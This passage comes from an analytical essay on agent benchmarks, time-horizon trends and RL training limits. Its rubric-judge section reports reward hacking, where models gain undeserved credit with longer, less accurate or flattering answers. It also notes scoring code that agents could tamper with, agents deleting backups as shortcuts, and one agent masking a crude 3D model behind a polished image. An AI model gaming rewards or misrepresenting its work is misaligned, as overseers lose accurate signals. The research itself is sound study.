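The shops show agents in realistic conditions but provide no human results for comparison. Two tests from 2025 include human results. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task contains full instructions and any files the agent needs, such as a request for a price quote and a spreadsheet of prices. An expert in the same occupation compares the agent's work with a professional's, without being told which is which.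 The score is the share of comparisons that the agent wins or ties.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests agents on whole projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly bought from people on the hiring site Upwork. The median project cost $200 and the average was $633. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. An agent succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators judge the work as a whole, like the maintainers who reviewed code. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards.

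| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, 220 of them in the graded set | 240 projects in 23 categories |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides, emails | 3D models, videos, drawings, audio, web apps |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
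| Later in 2026 | 1,861 Elo points (Claude Opus 5), on a version without human work | 21.25% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The February scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. The later GDPval figure, reported in *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, is on a different scale. It comes from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which an AI judge compares models only with each other. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Fable 5 by more than 100 points, which on the usual Elo scale means the judge would prefer Opus 5's work about 64% of the time. This lead doesn't show how often either model would beat a professional.

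The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in July that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, has since listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% on its leaderboard. This means Opus 5.5 succeeded on 51 of the 240 projects and Astra on 50, while the best agent when the index launched succeeded on six.

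Better software contributed to this rise. At launch, agents on one set-up had an hour per project, and the average attempt cost $2.34. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

GDPval also shows how much time it takes to check work that no program can reliably score. A professional needed 404 minutes on average for a task in the graded set, GPT-5 about 4.5 minutes, and an expert 109 minutes to review the result. Suppose a professional tries GPT-5 once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected time is

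4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

So a model that works 90 times as fast as a person makes the whole job only 1.12 times as fast. If checking were instant, the job would be about 1.6 times as fast. These figures slightly understate the speedup, because some of the model's work that is judged worse than a professional's is still good enough to use.

That distinction matters more when an action can't be undone. Other experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost and called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That is at most about one task in 50 overall. This rate may be tolerable if someone reads the work before using it, but it would be far too high for an agent that sends the quote or the medical advice itself. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes.

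### Why are the scores so far apart?

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so the gap isn't due to different models. Irreversible actions, scarce resources and unclear causes can't explain much of the gap either, because in both tests an agent hands in files and nothing happens to a real customer, budget or system. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) removes much of what makes freelance work messy by excluding work on a client's live services, work that requires talking to the client, and work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

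Missing context explains little of the gap either, because both tests supply everything the agent needs. But it does make work harder. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval instructions to 42% of their length, which left it to work out where to find data and how to approach the task. GDPval scores therefore probably overstate how well agents would do with a short request from a manager.

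**Project length.** Remote Labor Index projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer, and may even rise slightly. On GDPval, agents did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. So length may matter for office work, but there is no sign that agents would have done better on the index if its projects had been shorter. The longer projects could be of kinds that suit AI, which would hide an effect of length.

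**Strictness of grading.** GDPval is in one way a stricter test than the index, which measures whether a client would accept the work. On GDPval, usable work counts as a loss if the professional's is better. Experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing work as bad or catastrophic. If GDPval had measured whether the work was usable, GPT-5 would have scored roughly 80% instead of 39%, and the gap between the two benchmarks would have been wider.

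The evaluators on the index knew which work came from an AI and had been warned in training about common AI faults, so they may have been harsher. They agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but that is weak evidence of good judgement, because two evaluators who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. As a better check, two of the paper's authors re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects and found no good AI work that the evaluators had rejected. This puts the rate of such mistakes below about 6%, so correcting them could have raised the launch score from 2.5% to 8% at most.

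**Visual work and file formats** probably explain most of the gap. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval is mostly research and writing, while the index mostly asks for visual or audio output, which models handle less well than text. Some of this contrast is deliberate. Mazeika and colleagues left content writing out of the index because AI could already do many of those projects. Early agents also lacked suitable software because they used Linux computers, which don't run programs such as Photoshop.

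The failures fit this explanation. At launch, 17.6% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and code for charts. Formatting matters less on GDPval. A prompt that made GPT-5 look at its documents before submitting them removed the black squares in more than half of its PDFs, but raised the model's win rate by only 5 percentage points.

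Unmeasurable success affects both tests, but it may be a bigger problem on the index because agents have more trouble checking visual work than text. An agent can reread a report, but to check a building design it has to open the 3D model and look at it from several sides. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and submitted it, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety says that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and that the added critic improves their results, but doesn't say by how much.

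The Center also built an AI judge that could open the files in the right applications, and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, the judge accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Even if it accepted every project that the humans did, about two thirds of the projects it accepted should have been rejected.

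## Does the way agents are trained explain these weaknesses?

The way developers train agents probably explains some of these weaknesses. Newsroom America credits much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning. This method needs tasks that a developer can restart, repeat many times and score, and each of the four features makes at least one of these steps difficult. Agents also coped much better with unexpected changes after practising on tasks that contained them. But agents are also weak at some work that a program can easily score, so the training method can't fully explain their weaknesses.

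### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict text. It then attempts tasks in reinforcement learning, and the developer's software adjusts it to make behavior that led to high rewards more likely. If a program computes the reward by checking the result, developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

*UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires each training task to have an instruction, a fixed starting state, a finished state that the task's creator can reach, and a program that scores the starting state 0 and the finished state 1.

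A common version of the training, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has four steps:

1. Start several attempts from the same state. The model picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. Score each attempt with the program.
3. Compare each score with the group's average.
4. Adjust the model so that the words and commands in above-average attempts become more likely, and those in below-average attempts less likely.

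The direction and strength of the adjustment depend on each attempt's advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r

where r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts in the group.

Suppose an agent tries four times to fix a bug and only one attempt passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all four attempts 81% of the time, so on very hard tasks this method wastes most of its attempts.

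In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a different version to train an agent that types commands into a computer. A second model, the critic, learns to predict the reward. The software compares each attempt with that prediction instead of with other attempts, so the agent doesn't have to repeat a task from the same state. The agent still needs a lot of practice. It went through 15,000 tasks three times, or about 45,000 attempts.

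### Which requirement each feature breaks

Developers train agents on copies of systems that they can restore, because an agent that has deleted a live database can't try again from the same state. In a copy, a destructive command does no lasting harm, and it lowers the reward only if the scoring program checks for the damage. If the task is to free disk space and the program measures only free space, deleting the sole backup gets the same reward as deleting old logs, so training reinforces both. This may be one reason agents so often take risky shortcuts. A program that also checked the backup would remove the incentive.

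Scarce resources rule out tens of thousands of attempts. The 15 real businesses that agents ran for 77 hours lost an average of $183 each. At that rate, 45,000 attempts would lose about $8 million, and each business would need its own customers.

Unclear causes make the reward noisy. Suppose one attempt at running the online shop sets a price that averages 20 orders a week, and another sets a price that averages 18. By chance, the worse price will still sell more in about one week in three, and training would then strengthen the wrong choice. More attempts would average out the noise, but they would use up more customers.

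Comparing attempts within a group solves part of the problem, but an agent at work has no such group to compare itself with. If several copies of the shop could trade in the same week, subtracting their average result would remove the effect of anything that influenced them all equally, such as the season.

If no program can measure success, there is no reward to compute. This obstacle is deeper than the others because simulation doesn't remove it. Developers can simulate deletions, small budgets and random failures, and several benchmarks already do. But a simulated research laboratory would still need a way to score a research idea.

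### Giving credit to the right step

T1's tasks could take more than 300 turns. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent finds the right diagnosis at turn 12 but fails because it deletes the wrong file at turn 280, training discourages both actions equally. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes the opposite error, where training reinforces useless steps in a successful attempt. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, adds that a single reward at the end gives a sparser and noisier signal per step as tasks get longer.

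One remedy is to reward partial success. Yang and colleagues first trained a model with a pass-or-fail reward, and it never did better than the model they had started from. They then trained T1 with a reward based on how many of a task's individual checks passed, and its score rose from 49.4% to 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks it had not trained on. However, the two training runs also used different tasks and starting models, so the change in reward may not explain all of the improvement.

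Developers can also compare the actions an agent took from the same intermediate state in different attempts. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* warns that these comparisons are unreliable when few attempts pass through a state. On a live system, few attempts would normally pass through the same state, because the same situation rarely comes up twice.

A third option is to reward good habits during a task. Singh and colleagues tried this with agents that had to label each action by its purpose, such as inspecting or revising. Without extra rewards, their agent solved 37.9% of tasks whose environment had secretly changed. Two sets of rewards for good sequences of labels raised that only to 38.0% and 38.8%, and a third lowered it to 25.1%. The rewards changed the agent's behavior much more than its success rate.

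Slow rewards cause a different problem. T1 needed about 88 updates of roughly an hour each, or less than four days. If every reward took four weeks to arrive, 88 updates in a row would take nearly seven years. Developers could keep training the model while they waited, but the rewards would then be for the actions of a much older version. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which standard methods broke down when the model learned from attempts made eight updates earlier, although some modified methods did not.

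Even among tasks that take no more than a few hours, training favours the quick ones. To save time, T1's software launched more attempts than it needed and cancelled the slowest. In one measured update, it cancelled 48 of 561 attempts. The agent therefore got less practice on slow tasks, which tend to be the hardest.

Research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas, may be an extreme case. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out a common argument that even peer reviewers often can't tell how much an idea will matter. On this view, an idea's importance becomes clear only with time, so AI judges and simulated research can't provide suitable rewards. This assumes that nothing available early predicts an idea's impact well enough to train on. But experienced researchers' first opinions could provide a noisy reward if they are even moderately accurate.

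### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

Training a model on checkable tasks improves its performance on other tasks, but less than training on those other tasks directly. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They kept the training algorithm the same and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward. For open-ended conversation, the reward came from a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences between answers.

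The table shows results on MATH500, a mathematics test, and on two tests of open-ended conversation, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with another model's.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, scored by a program | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Half mathematics scored by a program, half chat scored by a reward model | 81.0% | 46.5% | 76.3% |
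| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Mathematics training produced 45% of the AlpacaEval gain that chat training did, and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain. More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, scored only 30.3% and 65.0%. Chat training, by contrast, improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did.

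The reward model and the AI judge may give high scores to similar answers, which would exaggerate the benefit of chat training. Length and formatting don't account for the gap on Arena-Hard, which remained after an adjustment for both. But this was a small model giving single answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents that work for hours.

Singh and colleagues tested agents more directly. They trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 command-line tasks, then tested it on ordinary tasks and on versions with a hidden change. In two of the training runs, half of the training tasks also had hidden changes.

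| Training tasks | Success on ordinary tasks | Success on changed tasks | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| All ordinary | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Half changed, based on different tasks from the ordinary half | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| Half changed, based on the same tasks as the ordinary half | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |

When the environment changed, agents kept the same share of their ability after ordinary training as before it (last column), so the training doesn't seem to have made them more rigid. The gap grew from 29 to 46 percentage points because trained agents had more ability to begin with, and losing the same share of it was a larger drop in points.

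The effect of practising on changed tasks is much clearer. With the same number of training tasks, success on changed tasks more than doubled, while success on ordinary ones hardly moved. These agents were weak at handling surprises largely because their training contained few of them. The benefit was small on a harder set of tasks, though, where success on changed versions rose from 2.7% to 4.1% and 5.0%. The experiment also used only tasks that a program could score, so it doesn't show whether this practice helps with work that can't be scored.

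### Judges and rubrics as rewards

Developers can replace the missing program with an AI judge that scores work against a rubric, but the model may learn to raise its score without doing better work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this by training a small model to answer medical and scientific questions. At regular intervals, they checked how often three stronger AI judges all rejected the credit the model had newly earned on the rubric's criteria.

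When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two conditions.

The choice of judge also affected results on HealthBench, an outside test that uses rubrics written by doctors. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. The weak judge's own scores did not show the decline, so developers need another signal to decide when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second judge, from a different family of models, every 20 training steps.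 Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap was smallest around when the stronger judges' scores peaked.

But a better judge can't correct for a bad rubric. When the stronger panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher than the original's for completeness, but nearly three points lower for conciseness and almost one point lower for factual correctness.

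The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to including content such as facts or warnings, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors and other faults. The model could therefore earn points by writing longer answers, and it did, but those answers contained more false claims. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer can go wrong. Flattery and self-praise can also win points from AI judges, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

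AI models gave all the verdicts in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. This panel of models agrees with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but the researchers didn't compare its overall preferences with people's. A doctor might value the extra completeness more than the panel did.

Training can also combine rewards from judges and programs. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes research in which this worked better than using either alone. Yin and colleagues' mixture was best at mathematics but worse at conversation than chat training alone, perhaps because only half of its prompts were conversational. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) aims to learn a reward from expert writing instead, because models that train without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text. A model trained on such a reward can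 still exploit it by copying the typical features of expert writing without the substance.

### Practice in simulated workplaces

Simulations are a good way to practise handling irreversible actions, limited budgets and unclear causes, but they take a lot of work to build. T1's practice tasks all used the command line and involved no customers or colleagues, and an AI audit of 15,000 of them initially accepted only 5,902. A common fault to look for was a scoring program that enforced a requirement the instructions never mentioned, so that an agent would lose reward for failing to guess it.

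The scoring program also ran inside the environment the agent controlled, with nothing to detect tampering. Yang and colleagues relied on choosing good tasks to prevent cheating and list read-only tests as a future improvement.

Another weakness of a simulated shop is that its customers would follow rules that someone wrote. An agent could practise running the shop thousands of times and learn those rules instead of learning how to investigate real customers. Claude Fable 5.2 already recalled from a paper how the vending-machine simulation sets demand. Developers could vary the rules between attempts, much as Singh and colleagues varied their environments, so that agents would have to work out the rules each time.

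### Other explanations

Agents may be weak at messy work for other reasons, which make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Has anyone checked? |
|---|---|---|
| Training lacks these features | Practice with a feature reduces the weakness | Yes, for hidden changes, in small models |
| The tasks are harder for anyone | People's results fall as much as agents' | Rarely, because few experiments include people |
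| Agents lack context or memory | Giving them the missing information restores their performance | Yes, with large but incomplete gains |
| Developers have invested less in this work | Agents are also weak at neglected work that a program can score, and improve with equal effort | Partly |

People find some of these tasks hard too, including the object puzzle and METR's longer tasks. But shared difficulty can't explain why people overtook 2024 agents on research tasks when both had more time. Singh and colleagues' training results don't settle whether training explains the weaknesses either, since people might also handle surprises better after practising on thousands of them.

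A large part of what agents lack here is probably skill, although information also helps. When Singh and colleagues told agents what had changed, the agents recovered 71.7% of the lost success on average, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. But GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts without being told. GPT-5.5 revised its plan in 77.5% of attempts and Grok in only 47.1%, so Grok mostly had the evidence and failed to use it. Practice on changed tasks also helped the small model without giving it any more information.

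Poor memory can also look like poor judgement. In one of Yang and colleagues' training runs, a mistake in the settings made 98.3% of the full summaries of earlier work fail. The agents repeated work they had finished, and the average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30. Memory and training overlap as explanations, because an agent that forgets what it did during training also gets lower-quality practice.

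The evidence on whether agents fail more at tasks they had less training on is mixed. Most of T1's remaining failures are in machine learning, data science and scientific computing, which few of its practice tasks covered. But only 1.3% of the practice tasks were debugging, and T1 solved every debugging problem in the test, presumably because skills from more common kinds of task carried over.

Agents are also weak at some work that a program can score. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and attributes this to problems such as poor perception. *UI-Mate* shows that developers can build practice tasks with automatic scoring for this kind of work, so a lack of reward doesn't explain the weakness. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those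 involving writing code to run models for users, although a program can test much of that code. The monitoring tasks may have been easier.

The effects of investment and training method are hard to separate because each influences the other. Developers get more for their money on work that a program can score, so they have a reason to neglect other work. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting equal effort into both kinds of work. Yin and colleagues came close to this by using 5,000 prompts for each, and chat training produced large gains in conversation. This result favours the investment explanation, at least for conversation, where many human preferences were already available to train the reward model. To train agents to choose research directions or keep customers for years, developers would first have to collect judgements or wait for results.

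## Are agents improving more slowly on tasks with these features?

On mildly messy software tasks, agents improved about as fast from 2023 to 2025 as on clean ones. Progress on very messy work is harder to judge because almost nobody has tested agents on the same messy tasks year after year. The best record of real work over time comes from OpenAI. Between March and October 2026, its agents doubled their success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks, roughly the pace that benchmarks would suggest. But the length of the tasks these agents finish 80% of the time may have grown much more slowly, which would matter most for irreversible work.

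### A lower level or a slower rate

Messiness could hold agents back in two ways. It could shorten their time horizon by a fixed factor, so that they reach each level later but improve just as fast. Or it could make the horizon double less often, so that the gap widens every month. The time needed to get from a horizon h to a longer horizon H is

time = D × log₂(H/h)

where D is the doubling time.

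Suppose the horizon on clean tasks doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate. If the horizon on messy tasks is one-eighth as long but doubles just as often, it is three doublings behind, or about 11 months. The delay stays at about 11 months as long as both horizons keep doubling at that rate.

Now suppose both horizons start at one hour, but the messy one takes 7.2 months to double. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, so agents would get there after about 27 months on clean tasks and 53 months on messy ones. The messy horizon would be about a third as long as the clean one after one year and a tenth as long after two.

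A single measurement can't show whether agents are improving more slowly on messy work. If their horizon on messy work is eight times shorter today, the gap may have been eightfold all along, or it may have opened in the past 22 months and still be growing.

If messiness lowers agents' success rates without slowing their improvement, the delay it causes is modest. In METR's 2025 result, success rates fell by about 8 percentage points for each messiness factor. Near a 50% success rate, and with a typical slope for METR's curve (β = 0.6), that is equivalent to a horizon about 1.5 times shorter, or two months of progress at the current pace. A research paper with 12 factors has about nine more than METR's average task, which would put agents some 17 months behind. This assumes that each further factor has as large an effect as the first few, and none of METR's tasks was messy enough to test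 that.

### The messier half of METR's tasks

To check whether agents were improving more slowly on messy tasks, Kwa and colleagues split their longer tasks into a messier and a cleaner half. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. Agents did worse on the messier half throughout, but Kwa and colleagues found no sign that progress on it was levelling off.

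Equal gains in percentage points aren't quite equal rates of improvement, because METR's curve is steepest in the middle. For tasks of a fixed length, the number of times the horizon has doubled is

doublings = [logit(p₂) − logit(p₁)] / β, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

and p₁ and p₂ are the earlier and later success rates. Going from 40% to 80% takes 3.0 doublings, while going from 10% to 50% takes 3.7. If the messier half started that much lower, agents were actually improving slightly faster on it.

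A large difference in the rate of improvement would have been visible. If agents started with a 10% success rate on a group of tasks and their horizon doubled every seven months, their success rate would rise by 45 percentage points over the 28 months of the comparison. If the horizon doubled every 14 months, the success rate would rise by only 17 points. So the result is decent evidence that mild messiness doesn't halve the rate of progress.

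It is much weaker evidence about the four features. Few of METR's short tasks are messy at all, so the messier half of them must have been fairly clean compared with ordinary work. METR's suite also has few tasks with scarce resources or irreversible mistakes, and none that a program can't score, so the split provides little evidence about progress on those kinds of task. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

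Kwa and colleagues also repeated their method on the open-source problems of SWE-bench Verified and found faster progress, with the horizon doubling in about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. But the human times for SWE-bench are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. They suspect these estimates are too short mainly for the easy problems, which would make older models' horizons look too short and growth look too fast. The problems were also selected to be well specified and automatically checkable, which removed some of the messiness of real work.

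### Progress in other kinds of work

METR later compared nine existing benchmarks using the same kind of curve. For many of them it had only each model's overall score, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score, given the estimated human times for the tasks. The human times came from various sources. For OSWorld, in which agents operate a computer by sight, METR divided the lengths of demonstrations by 0.72, the success rate of the people who had tried the tasks, to allow for failed attempts.

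These are the results for the best models of the first half of 2025:

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Science questions, mathematics and programming contests | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer or a website | About 2 minutes | Similar |
| Driving a car (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months |
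| Questions about videos | None, because length hardly predicts success | None |

Computer use is a clear example of an area where agents perform worse but are not improving more slowly. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of nearly two years, which is about the lag METR's chart shows. One likely cause was inaccurate mouse clicks, a narrow and fixable problem. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to them, though they would not explain poor results on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at the page.

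Driving is the exception, with a doubling time of 20 months. That means growth of about 50% a year, compared with an eightfold increase a year when the doubling time is four months. Driving is also the only one of these activities that METR measured in actual use, and the only one in which a mistake can kill somebody. Its slower progress fits the idea that agents improve more slowly where actions are irreversible. But it is a single case, and a car's driving system differs from a language model with tools in hardware, training data and purpose.

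The other comparisons vary the subject matter but not the four features. The agent can try again and a program marks the answer, whether the task is a contest mathematics problem or using a web page. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning. People may also tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. METR says it doesn't know how large the gap is between performance on benchmarks and on real tasks, or whether it is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress.

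### The trend in 2026

METR's estimates of how fast agents are improving on its own tasks have gone up. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table gives doubling times before and after this revision, with 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

| Period | 2025 suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
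| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR tested many of the same models in both versions, so the new tasks probably caused most of the change. Estimates for two GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, with a slightly different trend.

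Both versions of the suite consist of self-contained software tasks that a program can score, yet changing about a third of the tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth. A suite of tasks with live systems, small budgets and vague goals could easily have a different trend, and it isn't obvious whether progress would be faster or slower.

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between the two most recent figures in the revised column. They also found somewhat worse results on costlier tasks. A lower success rate at one date doesn't show that agents are improving more slowly on such tasks, whether the tasks are costly because they need expensive human labour or because the work itself uses up money or computing.

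Price isn't a reliable guide to difficulty. METR's comparison of benchmarks included SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs with real payouts. METR found no significant relation between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

The update's work on judgement also suggests progress, since within a year models went from clearly failing to design an adequate evaluation to roughly managing it. But we have no scale for comparing that improvement with a doubling of the time horizon. Newsroom America describes the central question as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work whose success is hard to measure. Measuring a separate time horizon for such work would require many tasks of different lengths, each with trustworthy human scores.

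### How firm are these rates?

Doubling times are much more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in November 2026, treating the human times as uncertain estimates instead of exact values. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If that error were the same for short and long tasks, it would shift the trend line without changing its slope, so the doubling time would stay the same.

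METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an average professional would need, and horizons are growing faster than they appear to be. Witkin objects that specialists would do the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, which would mean horizons are growing more slowly than they appear to be. Both could be right, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

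Time horizons are hardest to estimate for recent models. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying that the measurement is extremely noisy. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the current pace. In the revised suite, people completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A trend based on many models is less uncertain than any single estimate, but if the latest estimates are all too high or all too low, the most recent doubling time will also be wrong.

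Doublings of the time horizon also don't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons have grown exponentially. But they conclude that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI.

This makes it risky to compare doubling times between clean and messy work. An agent might have a horizon of 4 hours on clean tasks and 5 minutes on messy ones. If messy tasks have the same flat stretch, a small gain in ability could raise the messy horizon from 5 to 20 minutes while barely changing the clean one. The messy horizon would seem to grow faster, then slow down once it passed 30 minutes, but neither change would be evidence about the effect of messiness. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing success rates on fixed sets of tasks, as Kwa and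 colleagues did with their two halves.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Benchmarks can't show how agents are progressing in a workplace, where people give them whatever needs doing. OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its own researchers give to coding agents. It groups the tasks by how long it estimates a person would need, then estimates how many the agents finish without human help. Unlike METR's time horizons, these figures don't come from a fixed set of tasks that people have also been timed on.

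OpenAI gives success rates for two task lengths. The last two columns convert the changes into doublings of the time horizon, using the formula above with METR's typical slope of 0.6.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doublings in seven months | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.7 | 4.0 months |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.1 | 3.3 months |

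METR's 3.6 months is in the middle of these estimates. The assumed slope of 0.6 is reasonable here, because tasks in the longer group are roughly twice as long as those in the shorter group, and the drop in success between the groups implies a slope of 0.7 in March and just under 0.5 in October. If the figures are right, agents improved about as fast on real research tasks as on benchmarks.

However, these figures may not be comparable from month to month. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement could come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Researchers may learn which tasks agents are good at and delegate more of them, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

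The opposite can happen too, because people trust better agents with harder work. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers give it equal numbers of each, its overall success rate is 35%. A better agent that succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones would score 55% on the same mix. But if three quarters of its tasks are hard, it scores only 42.5%, a gain of 7.5 percentage points instead of 20.

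The mix of tasks has almost certainly changed, because the typical researcher's use of agents grew elevenfold. By October that researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, up from 0.5, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. Someone supervising many agents may also write hastier instructions and accept more failures, because each failure takes less of their attention. These changes would lower the success rate, but learning what to delegate would raise it, so the net bias is unknown.

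"Without human help" is also a strict standard. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A task that needs one correction may still be worth delegating when a researcher is at hand, but the correction may come too late if the action is irreversible.

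Agents' success rates vary widely by type of work. Besides the 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models, iXBT gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and evaluate models. Infobae gives 35% for launching training runs. The four features can't explain the order of these rates. They might explain why agents do better at monitoring runs, which uses few resources, than at launching them, which uses expensive computing time. But agents did even worse at writing the serving code, much of which they can test freely.

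These figures by type of work also show only the level of performance, because there are no matching figures for March. Monitoring may have improved quickly during the year while building evaluation environments hardly improved at all.

### Is real work falling behind the benchmarks?

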